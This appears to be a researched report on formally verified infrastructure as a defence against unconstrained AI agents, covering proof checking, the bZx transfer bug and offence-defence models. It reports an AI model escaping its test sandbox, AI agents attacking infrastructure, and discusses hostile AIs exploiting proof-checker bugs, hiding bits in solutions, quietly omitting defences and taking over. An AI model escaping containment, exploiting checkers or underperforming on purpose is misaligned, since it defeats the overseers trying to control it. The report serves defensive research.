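# Formally Verified Infrastructure as a Defence Against Unconstrained AI

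## The question and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, on every input that the mathematical model of the program allows. An older explainer from Brookings, the Washington think tank, traces the practice to the 1970s, when the defence community wanted better grounds than human judgement for trusting its software. For a long time it stayed in niches such as nuclear weapons and cars, because the proofs took specialists years.

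Some researchers now propose formally verified infrastructure as a defence against dangerous AI. Most proposals against that danger are forms of restraint, meaning rules or agreements that limit the building, training or use of general AI agents. Hardening instead changes the systems that an agent would attack, so that attacks fail whoever the attacker is. The question is whether hardening by proof alone could make society robust to unconstrained agents, meaning general AI systems that act on their own and are not held back by verification, law or an operator. The claim that it could is a strong one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for people who fund security work, makes the more modest claim that safeguards on AI models can help with the most advanced capabilities, and that society also needs protection of its own as those capabilities spread.

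Events in 2026 made the question urgent. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that in July, a model that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise broke out of its sealed environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through previously unknown flaws. The article also reports more than 20 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, in August 2026, up from about eight a month a year earlier. That count covers cyberattacks in general, so it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

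On 24 November Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases of attackers using AI agents against Swiss companies and infrastructure operators. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attackers got in every time. Two days later, the centre's director said that four of the five confirmed attacks had succeeded, including two of the three on infrastructure operators (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). Failed attacks often go unnoticed, so the success rate means little.

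Humans used the Swiss agents as tools, while the Hugging Face agent comes nearer to an unconstrained one. Their methods of attack also differ. The NCSC wrote that tools of the Swiss kind exploit guessable passwords and known flaws. A proof about a mail server's code doesn't help an operator who leaves the default password in place. Proof has most to offer against unknown flaws, and a flaw that a proof has ruled out needs no patch. Patching is the usual remedy, and the NCSC now wants critical patches installed on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. But Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* that water and electricity operators already struggle to patch in time.

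The other reason for asking now is that proofs have become easier to produce. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who had moved from formal methods to software testing because proofs would not scale, says a step change came with the AI models of late 2025. In May 2026 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called for teams to build security-critical software with AI-written proofs. The same month Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputed the claim that AI bug-finding makes secure code impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reports that he is much more optimistic, largely because of AI-assisted verification.

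### A transfer between two accounts

A small program shows what a proof adds to a test. It moves money from one account to another:

```
transfer(sender, receiver, amount):
    s = balance[sender]
    r = balance[receiver]
    if s < amount: refuse
    balance[sender]   = s - amount
    balance[receiver] = r + amount
```

A reasonable specification is that a transfer never changes the total of all balances. Suppose Alice has 100 and Bob has 50. If Alice sends Bob 30, they end with 70 and 80, and the total is still 150. The program passes this test, and it also passes when a careful tester tries transferring zero, Alice's whole balance, or more than she has.

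If Alice sends 30 to herself, the program reads her balance twice, so *s* and *r* are both 100. It writes 70 into her account and then overwrites the 70 with 130, so the transfer creates 30. If she sends herself her whole balance, it doubles, and ten such transfers turn 100 into 102,400.

In September 2020 an attacker exploited the same mistake in bZx, a lending service that runs on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money). The faulty code, reproduced in *DeFi 项目 bZx-iToken 盗币事件分析* (昏鸦, 2020), did not check whether the two addresses differed. *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo et al., 2020) attributes the fault to a single misplaced line, which two security firms had missed in 19 person-weeks of auditing. The attacker gained control of about $8 million and returned it after being caught, according to The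 Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*.

A proof covers all inputs by sorting them into cases. Let *x* be the sender's balance, *a* the amount and *T* the total. If the sender and receiver are different accounts, one balance falls by *a*, the other rises by *a*, and the total is *T* − *a* + *a* = *T*. If they are the same account, the program leaves *x* + *a* in it and the total becomes *T* + *a*, so the specification is false for every amount above zero. Anyone attempting the proof gets stuck at this second case, which describes the bug.

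The repair is to read the receiver's balance after debiting the sender. In a self-transfer the program then reads *x* − *a*, adds *a*, and ends with *x*. Two short cases now cover every pair of accounts and every amount. Park's *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How* works through this version in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, with a one-line specification. It also covers the creation and destruction of tokens. This matters because if every operation preserves the total, so does every sequence of operations, and even an attacker who adapts cannot find an order of moves in the model that breaks the rule.

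*Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) showed that testing would also have caught the bZx bug, by having a computer generate inputs and check a stated property on each. So a good part of the benefit comes from writing down the right property, whether it is then tested or proved. A proof adds the guarantee that the property holds for every input. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

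### Three strengths of claim

"Verified" can mean quite different things. The least demanding claim in common use is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to failures of memory safety, though the share depends heavily on the programming language. Some languages, such as Rust, enforce memory safety through rules that researchers have proved sound. The faulty transfer could still be memory-safe, however, because it accesses only the two balances it is supposed to, even though it does the wrong sum.

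Full correctness means that a program meets its whole specification. For the transfer, this means refusing when the balance is too small, otherwise moving exactly the stated amount, and leaving every other account unchanged. Conserving the total is only part of this, since a program that does nothing would also conserve it. The seL4 microkernel, a very small operating-system core that isolates programs from one another, has a proof of full correctness.

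A security property is a guarantee that no attacker can bring about a particular outcome. One example is that nobody can lower Alice's balance without her consent. This does not follow from the conserved total, because a thief who moves Alice's money to Bob leaves the total unchanged. Park's simplified token has no permission check, yet its proof still succeeds. Isolation is the security property that matters most for infrastructure. In a strict form, it means that if two runs of a system differ only in what program A does or holds, program B observes the same thing in both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives further examples, such as keeping an AI agent within approved systems and limiting what data can leave.

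The three do not form a simple hierarchy. A program can meet its specification and still leak if the specification permits the leak. Someone has to prove separately that the specification rules the leak out.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

Proofs about real software are long. According to Donaldson, seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and around 165,000 lines of proof. Finding such a proof takes ingenuity and patience, but checking it is mechanical. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and a proof checker, a small program with no AI in it, rejects the proof if any step fails.

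So it makes no difference who wrote the proof. An AI model can propose a hundred bad proofs and one good one, and the bad ones only waste time. Park had an AI agent write the roughly sixty lines of proof for his token. He says that he does not read most of the proofs, only the statement of the theorem, and lets Lean check the rest. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent also writes the program, and the proving tool checks whether the program meets its specification. ARIA's call for proposals likewise states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

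This depends on the checker being right, and in July 2026 Lean's was wrong twice. In release notes of 22 July, Lean (2026) described a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the checker get any theorem accepted, even a false one, but did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days later Lean (2026) fixed another flaw, found by Ramana Kumar, that did defeat the recommended procedure. An independent checker called nanoda did not share this flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. The developers, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, attribute the flaw in Lean to a programming error and found no hole in the underlying theory.

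How much this matters depends on who writes the proof. An AI that merely makes mistakes would be very unlikely to hit on such a flaw, because reaching the second one required bypassing Lean's normal front end. An AI that wanted a false proof accepted could search for flaws. The remedy is to make the checker harder to exploit. Several teams have written independent checkers for Lean, and Lean (2026) argued in a June 2026 presentation that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch. *Lean4Lean* goes further by proving parts of a checker correct, and that work has turned up one bug of this kind.

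There is no such remedy for the specification. A checker compares a proof with a specification, but the specification itself can be formally compared only with another specification. It has to match what people want, and only people can judge whether it does. Mistakes in specifications are fairly common. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can also make its own job easy by choosing a property so weak that almost any program satisfies it. Donaldson advises reviewing specifications with special care and testing them as one would test a program.

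The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in the world. It includes the specification, the checker, the hardware and any unproved code. Park says that his proof concerns a model of the token and leaves open whether the deployed contract behaves the same way. In his model a balance can be a whole number of any size, while a real machine stores numbers of fixed width, which can overflow. In April 2026 a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) quoted the finder's account of two bugs in a proved program, both outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the unproved software that runs Lean programs.

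### Which systems, and what kinds of evidence

In this report, infrastructure means the software that most institutions depend on, including the suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecoms that Swiss authorities count as critical infrastructure. The report covers four areas: operating systems, including the software that keeps cloud customers' data separate; networks, including their protocols and encryption; financial protocols like the one that bZx ran; and biosecurity controls, chiefly the screening that companies making DNA to order use to try to refuse dangerous requests. Few people expect to prove all of this software correct. Buterin suggests a small verified core, with the less important parts confined in sandboxes around it.

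The areas differ most in how easy the specification is to write. Conservation of money can be specified in one line. Isolation between programs takes far more work to specify, but engineers broadly agree on what it means. Defining a dangerous DNA sequence would require answering biological questions that no proof checker can answer.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether this defence would work. Arguments and formal models of attack and defence show what follows from their assumptions, and much of the dispute is over those assumptions. A proof such as seL4's establishes a property of one system, assuming its trusted base is correct. In attack trials, experts or AI agents try to break proved and ordinary systems, and a failure to break in shows only that those attackers did not succeed in the time they had. Experiments with AI that writes verified software measure how much the labour has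 fallen, mostly on programs much smaller than an operating system. Faults found in verified software already in use show where the trusted base fails in practice. Incident reports describe how intruders get in, but cover only the intruders somebody noticed. There is little evidence on cost, or on how long it would take to replace the world's existing software, beyond a few completed projects and expert judgement.

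## The argument for hardening instead of restraint, and the objections

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control over AI of general human ability is to build it so that it provably meets requirements that people set. They wrote that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. The AI can therefore be a black box, as long as it supplies a proof that each action it recommends is safe and a checker rejects any action without one.

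The argument for hardening has its political origin in d/acc, or defensive acceleration, Vitalik Buterin's policy of speeding up technologies that favour defence instead of slowing technology in general. The policy goes back to *My techno-optimism*, an essay he wrote in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) insists that the defences must not increase the power of a central authority. He thinks that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that easy attack leads to a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

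Neither Buterin nor Omohundro wants to give up restraint completely. The claim that hardening could replace it is stronger than anything they defend, and it needs all five of these premises:

1. An unconstrained agent can do large-scale harm only by getting through systems that people are able to harden.
2. People can describe those systems, and the harm they want to prevent, precisely enough for a proof about the description to hold in the world.
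3. A proof that holds against today's attackers also holds against far more capable ones.
4. Defenders will have the hardened systems in place before the dangerous agents arrive.
5. Restraint would fail or cost too much, and defenders can do without it.

### Harm that goes around the software

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Proofs about software wouldn't stop a disease, and Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, relies on physical defences instead. He roughly guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these measures work independently, they would together cut transmission by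 a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. He thinks a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles from spreading.

Buterin adds that these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. Formal verification directly helps to meet only the second condition.

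Omohundro also wants to prove that social institutions resist manipulation. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is more cautious. In a defence of the approach from early 2025, she wrote that it suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is poorly suited to anything that depends on what individual people do. An AI agent could persuade an engineer to open a connection without violating anything that had been proved about the system.

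A critic also pointed out to Omohundro that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground, outside every hardened system. Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge. His intended end state requires all AIs to operate on a single proven infrastructure, which would itself be restraint on a global scale.

So the first premise is false as it stands. A plausible weaker version is that many of the quickest ways for an agent to do harm go through software, and that closing them would leave it with slower and riskier ones. Buterin makes a similar point about deterrence, arguing that an AI that already holds a powerful position may not try an attack that would probably fail in part.

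### Describing the world well enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most general version of the method. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

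In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can write down enough physics, biology or human behaviour for proofs to apply to the real world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

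Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. If an adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers provided, proofs about the software are enough. Defending against physical attacks also requires a model of the device. This answers the Mars example well, because weather and worn parts cause much of the trouble on a space mission, whereas a remote attacker has to come in through the software or the people who run it.

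Ammann's answer to Dickson is more general and can be put in terms of two sets. Let *R* be everything the real system can do, and let *M* be everything the model allows. If *R* lies inside *M*, and a proof shows that nothing in *M* breaks the specification, then nothing in *R* breaks it either. So the model can be vague as long as it allows everything the real system can do. Her example is a model that only bounds a temperature below 50. That bound can be true and useful without being exact.

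This can go wrong in two ways. The real system *R* may do something outside *M* that the designers overlooked, and no proof can rule this out because *R* is part of the world, not a mathematical object. Or the designers may avoid this by making *M* so wide that it includes disasters, and then no useful system passes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down co-authorship, thinks that for any safety property worth having, no workable *M* avoids both problems. He called the claim that one exists "risible".

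Ammann proposes a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts, and switches control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, but the monitor still addresses the case where the designers overlooked something, provided it detects the divergence in time.

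For software the gap between *R* and *M* is much smaller, because people wrote the rules of the machine. Dickson himself thinks it is worth verifying the code that may soon run power plants and water works. More importantly for infrastructure, another participant in the debate thought current techniques could be extended to prove that a program resists attack, which requires a model of the program and of every input it could receive. He did not think they could be extended to prove that a program is harmless, because that would require a model of everything it might touch, including some old database server on the internet with an undiscovered flaw.

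Hardening has an advantage over the checker that Tegmark and Omohundro want to place between an AI and the world, because the checker has to determine whether an action is harmless, while a hardened server only has to withstand it.

Another of Dickson's objections also applies to hardened systems. A user who receives a proof about a machine can't easily check that it describes the machine in front of them, or that the machine has no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggested using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular system, but conceded that this requires trustworthy hardware. Her agency's 2026 plans still list this as an open research problem.

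### Missing demonstrations, and ARIA's change of course

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole agenda vaporware and said that no number of detailed papers would persuade him, though a demonstration project might. He accused its advocates, taken together, of arguing inconsistently. They point to closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but they say it matters because current AI needs rigorous guarantees, and current AI mostly works with natural language, where the method does not apply.

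Defenders replied that the main paper was less than a year old, that nobody had promised big projects for 2024, and that ARIA was paying for tests. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, and that AI might change the economics enough to bring it about, but he didn't consider it an AI safety agenda in its own right. Both sides therefore value verified software but disagree about how much danger from AI it would remove.

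ARIA's programme has since moved towards that common ground. In its original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a verified program between the AI and the world that lets through only what comes with a valid proof. That is a form of restraint, and it works only if nearly everyone who deploys powerful AI accepts it.

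The change came in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but Dalrymple now thought it more likely than not that he would pick nobody, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply most of those abilities. ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

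In the interview he gave only the speed of AI progress as the reason. The new programme thesis of May 2026 gives a second reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning AI models, and it moved that money to the tools for writing and checking proofs. The first application is cybersecurity.

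Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of their connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the open internet. Unlike a gatekeeper, a firewall protects the operator that installs it whether or not anybody else agrees. The move from gatekeepers to firewalls reflects a judgement about politics and doesn't show that gatekeepers were a bad idea. An agency that funds research is better placed to build a firewall than to negotiate a treaty.

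It doesn't settle Hatfield-Dodds's challenge either. Ammann points to HACMS, an older project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She adds that the work of proof has historically scaled badly with system size. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its success depends on whether AI changes that.

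### Attackers more capable than the defenders

Proof has its clearest advantage over testing on the third premise. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that however carefully people test a system, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A proof, like the one for the repaired transfer program, covers every input, so a cleverer attacker cannot find one that it missed.

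Ammann concluded from this that verified software "could plausibly allow us to exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". A proof that a whole class of bugs is absent helps only the defender, whereas attackers can also use an AI that finds bugs.

She makes the claim for a limited range of AI. The range starts with systems somewhat more capable than those that would greatly help a malicious person cause mass harm, and ends with systems not quite able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit exists because a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as its model says. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised".

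Her upper limit may be too generous, because an attacker wouldn't need new physics, only a known effect that the designers left out of their model. Omohundro argues that physicists already have complete laws for everything that happens under ordinary conditions. A critic answered that engineers rarely work from those laws. They use separate approximations for each kind of material or device, and leave wide margins for whatever the approximations miss. Those margins protect against accidents, but an attacker can look for the places where they are thin.

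The proof checker is another target. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that any mathematically verifiable tool from a superintelligence would exploit bugs in our checkers, or in human minds, so that people would misunderstand what the tool does. The Lean flaws of July 2026 make his claim about checkers less far-fetched. Independent checkers do not, however, help a reader who misunderstands the specification.

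Ammann partly answers the worry that an untrusted AI could hide something in a correct solution. The verifier could require a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so it would control at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Useful programs nearly always have very many acceptable versions, so for software it is more realistic to limit the number of bits than to require uniqueness.

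Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run because, if capable tools for finding bugs and writing proofs are openly available, developers will run them before releasing any code, and he thinks attackers will then find nothing left. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which is weak because it comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. He expects bugs to survive where human intentions are hard to state and in software that isn't critical to security, but he says neither exception covers whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

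That is too quick, because what counts as control of a hospital network or a power grid depends partly on intentions. In 2026 he gave more weight to such problems, warning that formal verification is not a complete solution because proofs can miss critical assumptions (Bankless, 2026).

### Who builds the defences, and when

Even if verified systems would withstand attack, somebody still has to build and install them, and by then AI will do much of that work. In *AI 2027*, the most capable AIs are all secretly hostile, and their makers trust them. Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is that such AIs could run an impressive programme of defensive projects that leaves out the few that would stop them, and nobody would agree that the omissions prove anything.

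Formal verification partly addresses this, because a hostile AI can't easily get a weak system past a proof checker. But an AI can claim it failed to find a proof, and a proof checker can't be used to verify that it tried. Tom Davidson suggested comparing the AI's list of promising defences with one that human experts draw up separately, and treating conspicuous omissions from the AI's list as a warning sign. He admitted a company in a race probably wouldn't do this.

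They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo fears that well-behaved AIs six months behind the hostile ones would lose. Davidson thinks six months matters little because an AI takeover, like any large physical project, would take years. For software, the relevant delay is the time institutions take to replace the systems they already run, which is much longer than six months. The next section covers models of attack and defence that bear on the disagreement about timing.

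Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI, made a more general objection in the same discussion. People rarely build defences before the first disaster, he wrote, and even after Covid-19 governments did not shut down risky research on viruses. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable when an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give every operator a reason to pay for hardening before a disaster, though a small water company may be unable to afford either the hardening or the damages.

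Dickson expected AI's help to come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at writing proofs, but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications before it became superhuman. Dalrymple's experience in 2025 is evidence against pessimism about proofs. The question is more open for specifications, and a large part of ARIA's money now goes to tools that help people write and audit them.

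### Whether restraint is dispensable

Buterin argues against relying on restraint because it doesn't last. Whoever finds the most deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead, he argues, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from limits, though he regards militaries as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He grants that slowing a technology has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far. His argument shows that restraint is unreliable over the long term, but it doesn't show that restraint is useless over the next ten years, and he doesn't think it is.

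Others hold that no amount of hardening would be enough against superhuman AI. Kokotajlo compares the problem to murder, which society deals with by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks offence generally beats defence with advanced AI, so the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy, and governments should agree internationally on how to develop them. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the United States and China are racing each other and that both hold a veto in the UN Security Council.

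If Kokotajlo is right about offence and defence, hardening alone fails however good the proofs are. Ammann's position is compatible with this. She says the approach is no cure-all and doesn't cover AI above her upper limit, so anyone who expects such AI soon needs restraint as well.

### Restraint as a way to buy time

A different view, which Buterin himself holds, treats restraint as temporary and useful mainly because hardening takes time. He writes that superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, because civilisation would have longer to prepare.

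If liability rules proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would add a chip to industrial AI hardware so that the hardware runs only with new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would apply to all devices, so nobody could authorise only a favoured company. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he gives no evidence for that ratio.

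A pause of this kind could slow formal verification. The main reason to expect fast hardening is that AI now writes proofs, and it does so on the same industrial hardware that the pause would restrict. After a 90% cut, proof-writing would have to share the remaining tenth of computing power with everything else. Defenders would gain time but lose most of their AI labour, unless the signing bodies reserved what was left for defence. Limiting the training of more powerful models while leaving existing ones running would suit hardening much better.

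Restraint also depends on hardened systems. A treaty on computing power would do little if a government could tamper with the chips or forge the reports. Ammann suggests proving to all parties that a data centre has stayed under an agreed limit during training, without revealing anything else about what it did. Buterin expects much of the technology that secures hardware against attack to be useful for checking compliance with treaties. The chips that enforce a pause would also be an obvious target for any agent trying to keep running, so their firmware would be among the first things worth verifying.

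## Models of whether defence can keep pace with attack

Whether defenders have enough time depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort a defender needs to offset a given effort by an attacker. For computer systems, the usual view has been that attackers have the advantage.

### One flaw against all of them

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender who finds and patches flaws has to find them all. *The zero-days are numbered*, posted in April 2026 by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says the industry had long regarded zero exploits as unrealistic and aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

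A defender who relies on patching also can't tell when no flaws remain. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann mentions a serious flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code is among the most carefully audited ever written. The flaw survived for 27 years until Anthropic's AI models reportedly found it.

Some inputs may make a program break its specification. Patching eliminates these a few at a time, while a proof shows that there are none. The attacker's intelligence affects how quickly it finds such an input if one exists. If none exists, as with the repaired transfer program, no attacker can make the program break its specification, however capable it is.

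But *B* contains only inputs that the mathematical model describes. A capable attacker would instead look for places where the real machine departs from the model, or where the specification allows behaviour its writers didn't want. Intelligence matters again in that search. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN (2026) argued that AI security tools are good at finding what amount to bugs in the specification, meaning behaviour that no human could plausibly have intended. This is one person's opinion, but both bugs in the proved Lean program of April 2026 also lay outside the proof.

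The asymmetry therefore remains in the trusted base, where the attacker still needs only one flaw. The defender gains if the trusted base is much smaller than the program, or if so many systems share it that people can justify examining it closely.

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on how much both sides spend. Some earlier definitions treated it as a fixed ratio, which implies that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million will just overcome $2 million.

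In their model of cyberattacks, a system has *N* flaws and both sides search for them. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, and neither exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has *N* = 10 flaws and both sides spend the same amount looking for them. If each side finds 1, the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is 1 × 9/10 = 0.9. This number rises to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 when each finds 8 and to zero when each finds all 10. Extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

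They compare it to a wall along a border. An attacker can walk through any gap, so walling the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as walling half of it. Finding the last few flaws matters most for the same reason. If the defender has found 5 of the 10 flaws, an attacker who finds 2 can expect one of them to work. To expect one that works, the attacker must find 5 if the defender has found 8, and all 10 if the defender has found 9.

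The pattern holds only if the defender could in principle cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is true of missile defence, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would interfere with one another. Without full coverage, some attacking missiles get past, and adding missiles on both sides means more hits. For software, they assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They found that diminishing returns on effort don't change the basic pattern and that correlated discoveries favour the defender, which matters if both sides use similar AI tools that tend to find the same flaws.

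Another simplification favours the defender more, because the model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. This ignores the time it takes to write a repair and get everyone to install it, and much of the later modelling is about that delay.

In these terms, patching raises *D* and a proof lowers *N*. Suppose that 7 of the 10 flaws are memory errors and a proof rules them all out. If each side puts in 3 units of effort, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses falls from 3 × 7/10 = 2.1 to zero, because the defender finds all three remaining flaws. The proof lets the defender reach the favourable end of the curve with much less effort.

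### Whether the flaws run out

This argument depends on *N* being fixed. Mozilla thinks it nearly is, and wrote that "the defects are finite". It cited Firefox 150, which fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The team had seen no kind of flaw that humans could find and the model couldn't. They reasoned that attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort finding a single bug that machines missed, and that this advantage disappears once machines can find all such bugs. Mozilla also assumes that no future AI will find flaws beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. It warns that AI-written code might lose this property.

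ISRG (2026), the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, agrees that the number of flaws is finite for practical purposes. It guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. It adds that nobody could know whether all the flaws were gone, and that any change to the code, including a repair, might add a new one.

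Later discoveries fit this more cautious version. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more flaws in Firefox since April. *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (Tamindir, 2026) counts 167 flaws fixed in the release of 27 October, but that number can't be compared with earlier ones because Mozilla now records separately some flaws it used to group together. Finding more flaws doesn't refute the claim that the stock is finite. Either the first search missed some or new code introduced more, and the published counts don't show which.

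Such counts also depend heavily on how people search. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, describes work on the Linux kernel by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University. Their AI models found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 with a better workflow, and about 1,000 after training on the properties of known flaws. The team could no longer report the flaws as fast as it found them. Since changes in method can more than triple a count, it is weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

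*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) replaces the fixed stock of flaws with one that new code refills. Let *U* be the number of undiscovered flaws, *h* the number that new code adds each month, and *d* the share of the stock that searchers find each month. Ignoring flaws that disappear for other reasons, the stock changes by *h* − *dU* a month and settles at *U* = *h*/*d*. If new code adds 10 flaws a month, the stock settles at 200 when searchers find 5% of it each month, and at 20 if AI raises that share to 50%. The stock never reaches zero while the program keeps changing, and once it settles at either level, the team has 10 newly found flaws to repair every month.

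Getting from 200 to 20 also produces a one-off surge of repairs. Firefox seems to be in that surge, since 何 reports that the team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier.

A proof, or a language such as Rust, reduces *h* instead. According to Tamindir, 97 of the 167 flaws in the October release involved a program reusing memory it had already freed. Memory safety rules out that type of flaw, but Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

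### Illustration: a system of 200 parts

This example uses invented numbers to show how risk adds up. Suppose a system has 200 parts, each with a 1% chance of failing under attack in a given year, and the whole system fails if any part does. If the failures are independent, the system survives the year with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If proofs cut the chance of failure to 0.1% in 150 of the parts, the probability of survival rises to 0.999¹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 52%.

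Most of the remaining risk is now in the 50 ordinary parts, so in this example it is better to verify those than to perfect the 150 already proved. Making the 150 perfect would raise survival only to about 61%, whereas cutting the risk in each of the 50 to 0.1% would raise it to about 82%.

The illustration treats failures as independent, but real ones often have a common cause. Suppose the parts come in 20 groups of ten, and the parts in each group work or fail together because they share a component that has a 1% chance of failing. Then the system survives with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, without any proofs. But if thousands of other systems use the same components, one flaw makes all of them vulnerable at once. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a report by the company Black Duck that found open-source components in 97% of the commercial codebases it audited. Sharing also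 spreads the effort of each proof over more systems, and Ammann wants to start with software on which thousands of systems depend.

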